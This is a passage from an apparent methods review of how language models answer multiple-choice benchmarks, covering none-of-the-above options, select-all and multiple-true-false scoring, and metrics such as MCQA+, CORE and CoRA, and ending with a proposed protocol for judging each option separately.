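A low score may also come from errors in the rewriting. Nobody independently checked that none of the original options was correct for the new question. If GPT-5.2 left one of them correct by mistake and then chose it, its correct answer was marked wrong. These results are a reason to test newer models on rewritten NOTA questions that people have checked, but they don't establish that the newer models are as weak as those of 2024.

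### Why a model might avoid NOTA

Wang and colleagues take their "no answer" result as a sign that models don't fully recognise all the wrong options as wrong. A model that picks Sydney over "none of the above" (NOTA) may believe that Sydney is Australia's capital. But it may also avoid NOTA because the option is unusual, or assume that one of the cities must be right and choose the most plausible one. Elhady and colleagues cite research in which students also avoided NOTA, even when it was correct, because it lowered their confidence.

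The wording of the option matters a great deal. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* tried four phrases for the same idea and recorded how often models chose them when they were correct:

| Wording | LLaMA 8B Instruct | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| "No valid options" | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| "None of the options given is correct" | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
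| "None of the above" | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

The three distractors were the same in every row, so a belief in one of them can't explain why LLaMA chose "None of the above" more than twice as often as "Answer not found". Some of the failures must come from how models respond to the wording of the option. "Answer not found" reads like an error message, which may be why all three models chose it least often.

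The falls also varied by subject, with some of the smallest in mathematics and the largest in business ethics. The study suggests that in mathematics a model can calculate the answer first and then notice that it isn't listed, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with one another, which doesn't help when all of them are wrong. Another possibility is that business ethics questions more often have a defensible second-best option, despite the screening.

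Several changes to the test would help to separate these explanations:

| Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Make NOTA a wrong option on half the questions | The model picks or avoids NOTA whatever the other options are |
| Vary the wording of NOTA | The model dislikes a particular phrase |
| Replace Canberra with an odd but correct option, such as "The city where the federal parliament sits" | The model avoids any option that looks different from the rest |
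| State in the prompt that some questions have no correct answer in the list | The model assumes that one of the listed answers must be right |
| Ask separately whether the option it picked is true | The model believes the distractor |

The last change is the most direct test. If a model picks Sydney over "none of the above" but answers no when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, its mistake was about how to answer the multiple-choice question. If it answers yes, it has made the same error in both formats.

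Wang and colleagues ran both tests on the same filtered questions but published only the totals. GPT-4o failed to pick "none of the above" on 39.7% of its MMLU questions. Its true/false scores imply that it accepted at least one distractor on between 27% and 81% of them. With only the totals, we can't tell whether the two sets of questions overlap completely, partly or not at all.

### Selecting every correct option

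*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of select-all questions in this literature. It tested 27 models on 1,604 questions about legal documents, biomedical papers, news and other texts. Each question had roughly three to 15 options, with an average of about 3.5 correct, and the prompt said that every question had at least two correct answers.

*Exact match* is the share of questions on which a model selects all the correct options and no others. *Precision* is the share of its selections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct options that it selects. The last column compares the number of options selected with the number that were correct.

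| Respondent | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Average difference in number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |
| People without expertise | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 |

OpenAI's o3 did best, selecting all the correct options and no others on 41.8% of questions. Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected, on average, more than one too few per question, though the options it did select were usually correct. Xu and colleagues suspect that models learn to select too few from training on questions with a single correct answer, but they don't test the idea.

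Not every model selects too few options. Claude 3.5 Haiku selected slightly too many, and GPT-4.1 selected almost exactly the right number on average. But GPT-4.1 got the number right on only 45.5% of questions, so selecting too many on some questions largely offset selecting too few on others.

### Ranking errors and stopping errors

Xu and colleagues tried several changes on three of the models. Telling the models how many options were correct raised average exact match from 33.0% to 54.0%. This removes the threshold from the task, because a model told that three options are correct can pick the three with the most support without having to judge whether the third is good enough.

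On this reading, the models ranked every correct option above every incorrect one on about 54% of the questions. That share includes the roughly 21% of all questions on which they ranked the options correctly but selected too many or too few. On the remaining 46%, they made a ranking error that no threshold could fix.

Another change turned each question into several ordinary multiple-choice questions. A question with three correct and six incorrect options became three questions, each with one of the correct options and all six incorrect ones. The models answered all the questions in a set correctly 45.5% of the time.

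If a model's support for each option were fixed, this score should equal the 54.0%, because in both cases the model succeeds only if each correct option has more support than every incorrect one. The difference of 8.5 points suggests that support depends partly on the other options in the list or on the wording of the prompt. Random variation between answers could also contribute, because the model has to succeed several times in a row. The comparison covers only three models, so it is weak evidence that the simple threshold account is incomplete, but it is consistent with the elimination experiments described earlier.

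### The same options in a list and one at a time

Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of getting answers from seven small open models. In the first, the prompt listed all the options, and a program selected every option whose letter had a probability above a threshold. In the second, the model answered a separate yes/no question about each option.

| Model | Recall, list | Recall, separate | Precision, list | Precision, separate |
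|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 53.2% | 55.9% | 81.5% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3 7B | 35.7% | 72.4% | 87.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.8% | 60.6% | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| Bloomz 7B | 50.8% | 42.7% | 66.1% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.4% | 65.6% | 80.3% | 70.3% |
| Phi-4 mini reasoning | 30.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 45.8% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 40.3% |

Asking about each option separately raised recall and lowered precision for six of the seven models, which accepted more correct options but also more wrong ones. The DeepSeek model answered yes to almost every option, and its exact-match score fell from 8.9% to 0.1%. The other six models' scores improved at least slightly.

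Part of this contrast comes from the method. The letters in a list share a total probability of 100%, so three correct options can't each have 90%. Xu and colleagues chose each model's probability threshold on 100 practice questions, but they note that the probabilities fall so quickly after the first few options that a good threshold is hard to find. Separate yes/no questions don't have this problem, because each option gets its own probability.

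The method can't fully explain under-selection, since most of the larger models also chose too few options when they wrote out their selections. Making a model consider the options individually doesn't help either if the list is still there. When Xu and colleagues told three models to do this, the average shortfall grew from 0.25 options to 0.64.

Models accepted too many options in Wang and colleagues' true/false test, whereas they chose too few in the select-all results. When asked about each option separately, LLaMA 3 70B accepted an average of about 2.7 out of four when only one was correct. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, selected 1.1 too few from Xu and colleagues' lists. The questions and the models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the seven small models show a similar shift on identical questions. A model doesn't seem to use the same threshold for accepting an option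 in both formats, so how often it accepts wrong options as separate statements is a poor guide to how many it would select from a list.

Survey researchers have found a similar pattern in people, who tend to endorse more items when they answer yes or no to each one than when they tick all that apply. The causes may differ, however. A person can tick a few boxes and stop reading, whereas a language model receives the whole list as input. A person may also say yes out of politeness. The human results are a good reason to expect the format to matter, but they don't explain why it matters for language models.

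In Choice Funnel, a method from Xu and colleagues, the model picks the best option from a list, and a program removes that option and adds NOTA. The model keeps picking from what remains until it chooses NOTA or its probabilities meet a second stopping rule. The program also corrects for the model's preference for particular letters. Exact match was higher than with separate yes/no questions for all seven models, rising from 25.5% to 29.3% for Phi-3 7B and from 14.9% to 19.9% for Llama 3 8B. The gain can't be credited to NOTA alone, because the letter correction and the second stopping rule also contribute, but it shows that these models can make some use of NOTA when they have already picked a correct option and only need to decide whether to continue.

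## Scoring a model on every option

When a model leaves an option out of a select-all answer, it may have judged the option false or just passed over it. In a *multiple-true-false* question, the candidate sees the whole list of options and has to mark each one true or false, which removes this ambiguity. Biology teachers have used the format to find out how much a correct multiple-choice answer shows about what a student thinks of the other options.

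### Students who judge every option

Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018), in *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, compared the two formats in an introductory biology course. They wrote 36 questions, each with one true option and three false ones, and spread them over four exams. Each exam had two versions, and a question that was multiple choice in one version was multiple-true-false in the other, with identical wording. The analysis covers 194 students.

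On average, 67% of students chose the correct answer in the multiple-choice version, but only 36% of a similar group marked all four options correctly. If the groups were equivalent, at most 36 of every 67 students who chose the correct answer would have judged every option correctly, so at least 46% would have misjudged at least one. Couch and colleagues put this share at nearly half. They couldn't observe it directly because no student answered the same question in both formats, but the two groups had similar admission test scores and did about equally well on questions that were identical in both versions.

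The exams also included multiple-true-false questions with two or three true options. Otherwise, students could have noticed that every question had exactly one true option and treated each as multiple choice, marking the best option true and the rest false.

Guessing explains part of the gap. A student who guesses at random picks the correct option 25% of the time but marks all four options correctly only 6.25% of the time. If every student either knew all four verdicts or guessed at random, the multiple-choice result would imply that 56% of students know the answers, and the multiple-true-false result would imply 32%. These estimates should match, so the assumption is wrong.

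Brassil and Couch (2019), in *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*, used the same data to compare more detailed accounts. They fitted a Bayesian model to the answers in both formats at once to estimate hidden quantities. In the version that fitted best, some students have mastered the question and judge every option correctly. Others know that the key is true but also believe the most tempting distractor. The rest use "informed reasoning", and for them each option has an *attractiveness*, the probability that one of these students marks it true.

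In the multiple-true-false format, these students mark each option independently, apart from a slight preference for marking exactly two options true. In the multiple-choice format, they pick option *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = *o*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *o*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *o*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub>/(1 − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *a* is an option's attractiveness and *o* is the same quantity expressed as odds. Two invented students show what follows from this rule if we ignore the preference for two true options:

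| | Attractiveness of the key | Attractiveness of the three distractors | Chance of choosing the key | Chance of judging all four correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 80% | 60%, 50%, 20% | 59% | 13% |
| Student 2 | 50% | 27%, 20%, 6% | 59% | 27% |

Student 2's odds are a quarter of Student 1's for every option. Both students therefore have the same ratios between options and give the same multiple-choice answers, but Student 2 accepts far fewer distractors. Lowering all the odds by the same factor has the same effect as raising the threshold in the signal-detection model.

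The real answers had a similar asymmetry. The multiple-true-false answers alone predicted fairly accurately how often students chose each option in the multiple-choice version, but the multiple-choice answers were much worse at predicting how often students marked each distractor true.

Brassil and Couch also tested random guessing. Replacing informed reasoning with a 25% chance of choosing each multiple-choice option and a 50% chance of marking each statement true worsened the fit by 1,062 points on WAIC, a measure of how well a statistical model should predict new data. No other change they tried worsened the fit as much. Adding random guessing alongside informed reasoning improved the fit by only 0.8 points. They treated a difference of more than 2 as meaningful, so they left random guessing out.

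They conclude that the share of fully correct multiple-true-false answers closely estimates mastery, whereas multiple-choice scores exaggerate it by an amount that varies between questions. But the close match results partly from how they estimated mastery. They had no independent measure, such as interviews, and instead inferred it from the same answers, using a model that assumes every student with mastery marks all four options correctly.

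The gap in students resembles the one in language models but may have a different cause. The students saw all four statements together and could compare them, while Wang and colleagues' models received each one separately. A preference for marking two of the four options true can arise only when the student sees all four. Students may also accept a distractor because they hold a specific misconception, such as the belief that organisms can produce the mutations they need. A language model might accept the same distractor because of a bias toward answering yes or the wording of the question.

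### Scoring rules and their baselines

The simplest score is *statement accuracy*, the share of true/false verdicts that are correct. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of keys accepted and the share of distractors rejected. The table compares both scores with the all-options-correct rate for some simple ways of answering questions with one key and three distractors.

| Way of answering | Statement accuracy | Balanced accuracy | All-options-correct rate |
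|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "true" | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin for each option | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Say "true" to each option with probability 1/4 | 62.5% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Mark one option at random true and the rest false | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Accept the key and one distractor every time | 75% | 83% | 0% |

Statement accuracy is the easiest of the three to misread because most of the statements are false. On Wang and colleagues' filtered MMLU questions, GPT-4o scored about 78.5% on statement accuracy, barely above the program that always answers "false", and LLaMA 3 70B scored about 56%.

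Any strategy that ignores the content of the options has a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-4o scores 84% and LLaMA 3 70B scores 69%. Models with the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. A model that accepts 98% of keys and rejects 50% of distractors scores 74%, as does a model that judges 74% of keys and 74% of distractors correctly. If each model's verdicts on the four options are independent, the first judges all four correctly on 12% of questions and the second on 30%.

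The all-options-correct rate matches the claim in dispute most closely, but it depends heavily on the number of options. With ten options, guessing true or false at random gets every verdict right on only 0.1% of questions. A model that gets each verdict right 95% of the time, independently, judges every option correctly on 81% of four-option questions and 60% of ten-option questions. Scores from MMLU and MMLU-Pro therefore aren't comparable on this measure.

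Brassil and Couch suggest that teachers first calculate the share of fully correct answers to each question, then the share of correct marks for each statement, to find out where the remaining students went wrong. The same two steps would distinguish a model that accepts one tempting distractor on many questions from one that accepts every option on a few.

### MCQA+

Wang and colleagues proposed a broader score, MCQA+, that combines several of their tests. Each multiple-choice question appears in six forms, and the score is the mean of the accuracies on each form. The hard version leaves out the original question and the converted key. The one-sample version uses only one form of each question, so it needs no more answers than an ordinary test.

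The table applies the first two versions to two invented programs. The *perfect chooser* always picks the key when it is in the list, but it answers "yes" to every statement and never picks NOTA or answers "no answer". The *blanket rejecter* answers "no" to every statement, picks NOTA or "no answer" whenever it can, and otherwise guesses.

| Form of the question | Perfect chooser | Blanket rejecter |
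|---|---|---|
| Original question | 100% | 25% |
| Options in new orders | 100% | 25% |
| Key as a true/false item | 100% | 0% |
| Distractors as true/false items | 0% | 100% |
| NOTA in place of the key | 0% | 100% |
| No correct option, "no answer" expected | 0% | 100% |
| **MCQA+** | **50%** | **58%** |
| **Hard version** | **25%** | **81%** |

The program with no knowledge scores highest on both versions. Its lead is larger on the hard version because three of the four remaining forms require the model to reject something, and none tests whether it can also accept a true statement.

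The published MMLU results for models from 2024 or earlier were:

| Model | Original questions | MCQA+ | Hard version | One-sample version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.1% | 56.8% | 40.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 72.7% | 46.1% | 21.2% | 45.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 78.9% | 60.2% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 71.2% | 58.6% | 43.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.0% | 70.9% | 63.0% | 72.4% |
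| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 80.7% | 73.1% | 79.7% |

LLaMA 3 8B scored 18.3 points lower on MCQA+ than on the original questions, while GPT-4o scored only 1.7 points lower. GPT-3.5 rose from last place to third. But a model that rejected every option would beat LLaMA 3 8B on MCQA+ and every model in the table on the hard version.

Wang and colleagues say that MCQA+ reflects the models' abilities more accurately than the original questions. The average makes this hard to check, because it mixes tasks with different chance levels, such as 50% for a true/false item and 25% for a four-option question. It also includes two forms, NOTA and "no answer", that a model can fail without judging any distractor true. GPT-4o's 1.7-point loss could therefore combine a gain on converted keys with a much larger loss on NOTA questions. Publishing the six accuracies would have shown which judgements failed.

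The published averages also don't fit their description. Six times the MCQA+ score, minus four times the hard score, should equal the sum of the accuracies on original questions and converted keys. For GPT-4o on MMLU, that sum is 191.8, and subtracting its 82.4% on original questions leaves an impossible 109% on converted keys. The same problem occurs in five of the 14 combinations of model and collection. Wang and colleagues may have weighted the forms differently or used different questions for some of them, so the size of the drops is uncertain.

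The one-sample scores are within about three points of the full MCQA+ scores, so this version can substitute for the average and takes less computation. But it can't provide an all-options-correct rate, because the model never judges all the options of any one question.

### Combining accuracy with consistency

Other scores penalise a model when its correct answers change with the order of the options. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, put each question to a model in ten reordered versions. The *response consistency* of question *i*, RC<sub>*i*</sub>, is the share of these versions in which the model chooses the key. For any minimum consistency *c*, they calculate

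MCA(*c*) = (number of questions with RC<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *c*)/*N*,

where *N* is the total number of questions. MCA(1) is therefore the share of questions with an invariant correct answer. CAT is the name of the whole framework, which plots MCA against *c* and summarises the curve in an index called CORE:

CORE = AUCAR × (1 − *D*<sub>model</sub>/*D*<sub>worst</sub>).

AUCAR is the area under the curve. *D* is the distance between a curve and the flat line of a perfect model, measured with dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two series. *D*<sub>worst</sub> is this distance for a model that never chooses the key.

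CORE is roughly average accuracy squared, so it contains much less information about consistency than its formula suggests. A question that the model gets right in seven of the ten versions counts towards the curve until *c* reaches 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 to the area before we divide by *N*. The area is therefore the average accuracy across all reordered versions. The perfect model's line is flat, so warping makes no difference and the second factor also reduces to average accuracy.

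More exactly, with eleven thresholds from 0 to 1 and average accuracy *A*,

CORE = *A* × [*A* + (1 − MCA(1))/20].

The extra term comes from approximating the area with straight lines between the thresholds. The formula matches all eight model scores Cavalin and colleagues report for MMLU-Redux to within 0.004, and their scores for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, to within 0.003. Their scores for two other collections differ from the formula's results by up to 0.08, so the researchers may have calculated those slightly differently.

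The extra term even favours inconsistency. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly in all ten orders and the rest in none, while another answers every question correctly in six of the ten orders. The second model has no invariant correct answers, but its CORE score is higher (0.39 against 0.37).

MCA(1) would have been more useful on its own. On MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, the small model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B had a higher average accuracy than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (65.9% versus 56.8%), but it answered fewer questions correctly in all ten orders (33.2% versus 39.0%). CORE still ranks Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B higher (0.424 versus 0.318).

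The same IBM team had earlier proposed a score called CoRA. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, varied the distractors as well as the order. They replaced one distractor with NOTA, for example, or paired the key with a single distractor, which gave 26 versions of a five-option question. If *A* is now accuracy on the original questions and *A*<sub>all</sub> is the share of questions the model gets right in every version,

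CoRA = *A* × [1 − (*A* − *A*<sub>all</sub>)].

On MedQA, GPT-4o had an *A* of 85% and an *A*<sub>all</sub> of 73%, for a CoRA score of 0.74. MedLlama3, a small medical model, fell from 74% to 18% and scored 0.32. The part in square brackets, which is supposed to measure consistency, was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for MedLlama3. A program that guesses among five options would get 0.80 on that part, because its accuracy is only 20% to begin with and can't fall by more than 20 points.

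Both CORE and CoRA keep the correct answer among the options in every version of a question. A model that always picks Canberra could therefore get a perfect score on both, even if it says yes when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### Using the choice of wrong option

Ordinary scoring treats choosing Sydney and choosing Perth as the same mistake. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, adapted a *nominal response model*, a statistical model from educational testing that takes account of which option the candidate prefers. It gives each language model *j* an ability θ<sub>*j*</sub>, and gives option *k* of question *i* a slope *a*<sub>*ik*</sub> and an intercept *c*<sub>*ik*</sub>. The probability of choosing the option is

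*P*(*k*) = exp(*a*<sub>*ik*</sub>θ<sub>*j*</sub> + *c*<sub>*ik*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*a*<sub>*im*</sub>θ<sub>*j*</sub> + *c*<sub>*im*</sub>).

The intercept describes an option's basic appeal, and the slope describes how that appeal changes with ability. For example, models of middling ability may choose a plausible distractor more often than very weak or very strong models do. Fei and colleagues added terms for three behaviors of language models: favoring certain positions, spreading probability more or less widely over the options, and guessing in a fixed pattern when a question is too hard.

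They fitted this model to the answers of 189 language models, released between February 2019 and May 2026, on 31,554 questions from 14 collections. In cases left out of the fitting, it correctly predicted a language model's preferred option 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method that used only whether answers were right or wrong. Its ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a human-preference ranking of 48 language models, compared with 0.87 for raw accuracy. They calculate that accounting for which wrong option a language model chooses doubles the statistical information that an average question gives about the model's ability.

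Fei and colleagues made good use of answers that ordinary scoring throws away, but their method does not show whether a language model considers a distractor true. They read the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to 100%, so the data show only how the options compare. Adding the same amount to the exponent for every option leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. To get a unique solution, they therefore require each question's slopes to add up to zero, and its intercepts to do the same.

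Suppose the exponents for Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are 3, 2, 1 and −1 in one language model, and 1, 0, −1 and −3 in another. Both models give the cities probabilities of about 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%. If the exponents also represented support in a true/false task, and the models accepted any city with an exponent above 0.5, the first model would accept three cities and the second only Canberra. No amount of multiple-choice data of this kind could distinguish the two models.

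### Requiring a reason for each option

*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* (Zhang and Nguyen, 2025), by two researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), tested whether 21 models could justify their choices. The models had to explain why the selected option was right and, on conceptual questions, why the others were wrong. The questions were the 448 in GPQA's main set and 500 exam-style questions about AWS products. Another language model compared each explanation with a reference solution.

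The *answer score* is ordinary accuracy. The *full score* counts only questions on which both the answer and the explanation passed.

| Model | GPQA, answer | GPQA, full | AWS, answer | AWS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 51.1% | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 54.0% | 43.8% | 88.8% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49.1% | 30.1% | 74.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 22.5% | 70.4% | 25.0% |
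| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 4.0% | 42.8% | 12.2% |

A full score can never exceed the answer score, so only the size of the drop is informative. On the AWS questions, the drop ranged from 9.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, to 45.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang and Nguyen report that models often misunderstood the technical concepts or couldn't explain why the other options were wrong.

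Some correct choices were luck. In a chemistry question about the number of oxygen atoms in a reaction's product, a model worked out the wrong product but still chose the correct option, because the wrong product and the right one each contain one oxygen atom.

The full score only partly tests a model on every option. For GPQA questions that require a calculation, the grading instructions don't require the model to explain why the other numbers are wrong. The published prompt also limits models to four or five sentences, which leaves little room to discuss four options. A missing explanation therefore doesn't show that the model believes a distractor.

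Familiarity with the expected kind of explanation also affects the drop. When the prompt included five examples with solutions, Llama 3.3 70B's drop on GPQA shrank from 26.3 to 19.9 points.

The grading is another source of uncertainty. A Claude model graded all the answers, and Claude models had the smallest drops on both collections. Their explanations may have been better, or the grader may have given higher scores to explanations that resembled its own. Zhang and Nguyen do not describe any comparison with human graders.

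Even when a model's explanation is perfect, the model wrote it with the whole list in its prompt and on the assumption that only one option is correct. Under that assumption, choosing Canberra means rejecting Sydney. The same model might still agree with a user who asks only whether Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### A protocol for testing every option

A study could compare choices with separate judgements as follows:

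1. Audit the options as described earlier, and remove questions with ambiguous ones.
2. Ask each multiple-choice question in all four rotations, or in all 24 orders if the budget allows. Record the option text the model chooses each time.
3. Put each option to the model in a new conversation, without the list, in two opposite wordings. Do this for all the questions, including those on which the model didn't give an invariant correct answer.
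4. Obtain the answers in the same way throughout. If the model may reason before it chooses, let it reason before it judges.
5. Report hits, false alarms and the all-options-correct rate, with the number of questions. Give the results separately for questions with an invariant correct answer and for the rest.

With four rotations, a four-option question needs 12 prompts, four for the choice and eight for the judgements. A study of 500 questions would need 6,000 prompts per model.

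The opposite wordings separate a model's view of an option from its preference for an answer word:

| "Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" | "Is it false that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accepts Sydney |
| No | Yes | Rejects Sydney |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction |
| No | No | Contradiction |

A model that answers "yes" to everything contradicts itself on every option. A model that reads "false" as "true" also contradicts itself, but if it otherwise judges well, it will mostly answer "yes" twice for keys and "no" twice for distractors. Comparing keys with distractors therefore helps to tell a yes-bias from a misread question.

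Researchers should report hits, false alarms, d′ and bias for each wording, along with the share of contradictions. The strictest all-options-correct rate counts a question only if the model judges every option correctly under both wordings. Coin flips would do this on only 0.4% of four-option questions.

Distractors from the same question aren't independent, and the uncertainty ranges have to allow for that. A simple way is to resample whole questions. If a test has 500 questions, a program draws 500 of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the verdicts for each one. It recalculates the scores, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, it should draw the same questions for both and calculate the difference between their scores each time.

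For *n* distractors, with *m* per question, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)],

where *p* is the distractor acceptance rate and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on distractors from the same question. The earlier margin of five percentage points, for 300 distractors from 100 questions and an acceptance rate of 27%, assumed independent verdicts. It rises to 6.7 points if ρ is 0.4, and to 8.7 if the model always gives the same verdict on all three distractors.

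The prompt shouldn't say that exactly one option is true. If the model also sees the list, it can then compare the options instead of judging each one, because knowing how many are correct removes the need for a threshold, as it did in the select-all tests. A model that ranks Canberra first can mark it true and the rest false. Its all-options-correct rate would then equal its ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, and random guessing would score 25% instead of 6.25%. The same can happen without a list if the model judges all four cities in one conversation, because once it has accepted Canberra it can reject the others without considering them.

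A useful extra condition could be to tell the model, in each separate conversation, that one in four statements is true. The model would still have no other options to compare, but it might say yes less often. If it then accepted far fewer false statements and almost as many true ones, a low threshold for saying yes probably caused many of the original errors.

Some questions imply on their own that only one answer can be right. A model asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia may recall Canberra and reject Sydney for that reason. The protocol doesn't need to prevent this, because the model would have the same information if a user asked the question.
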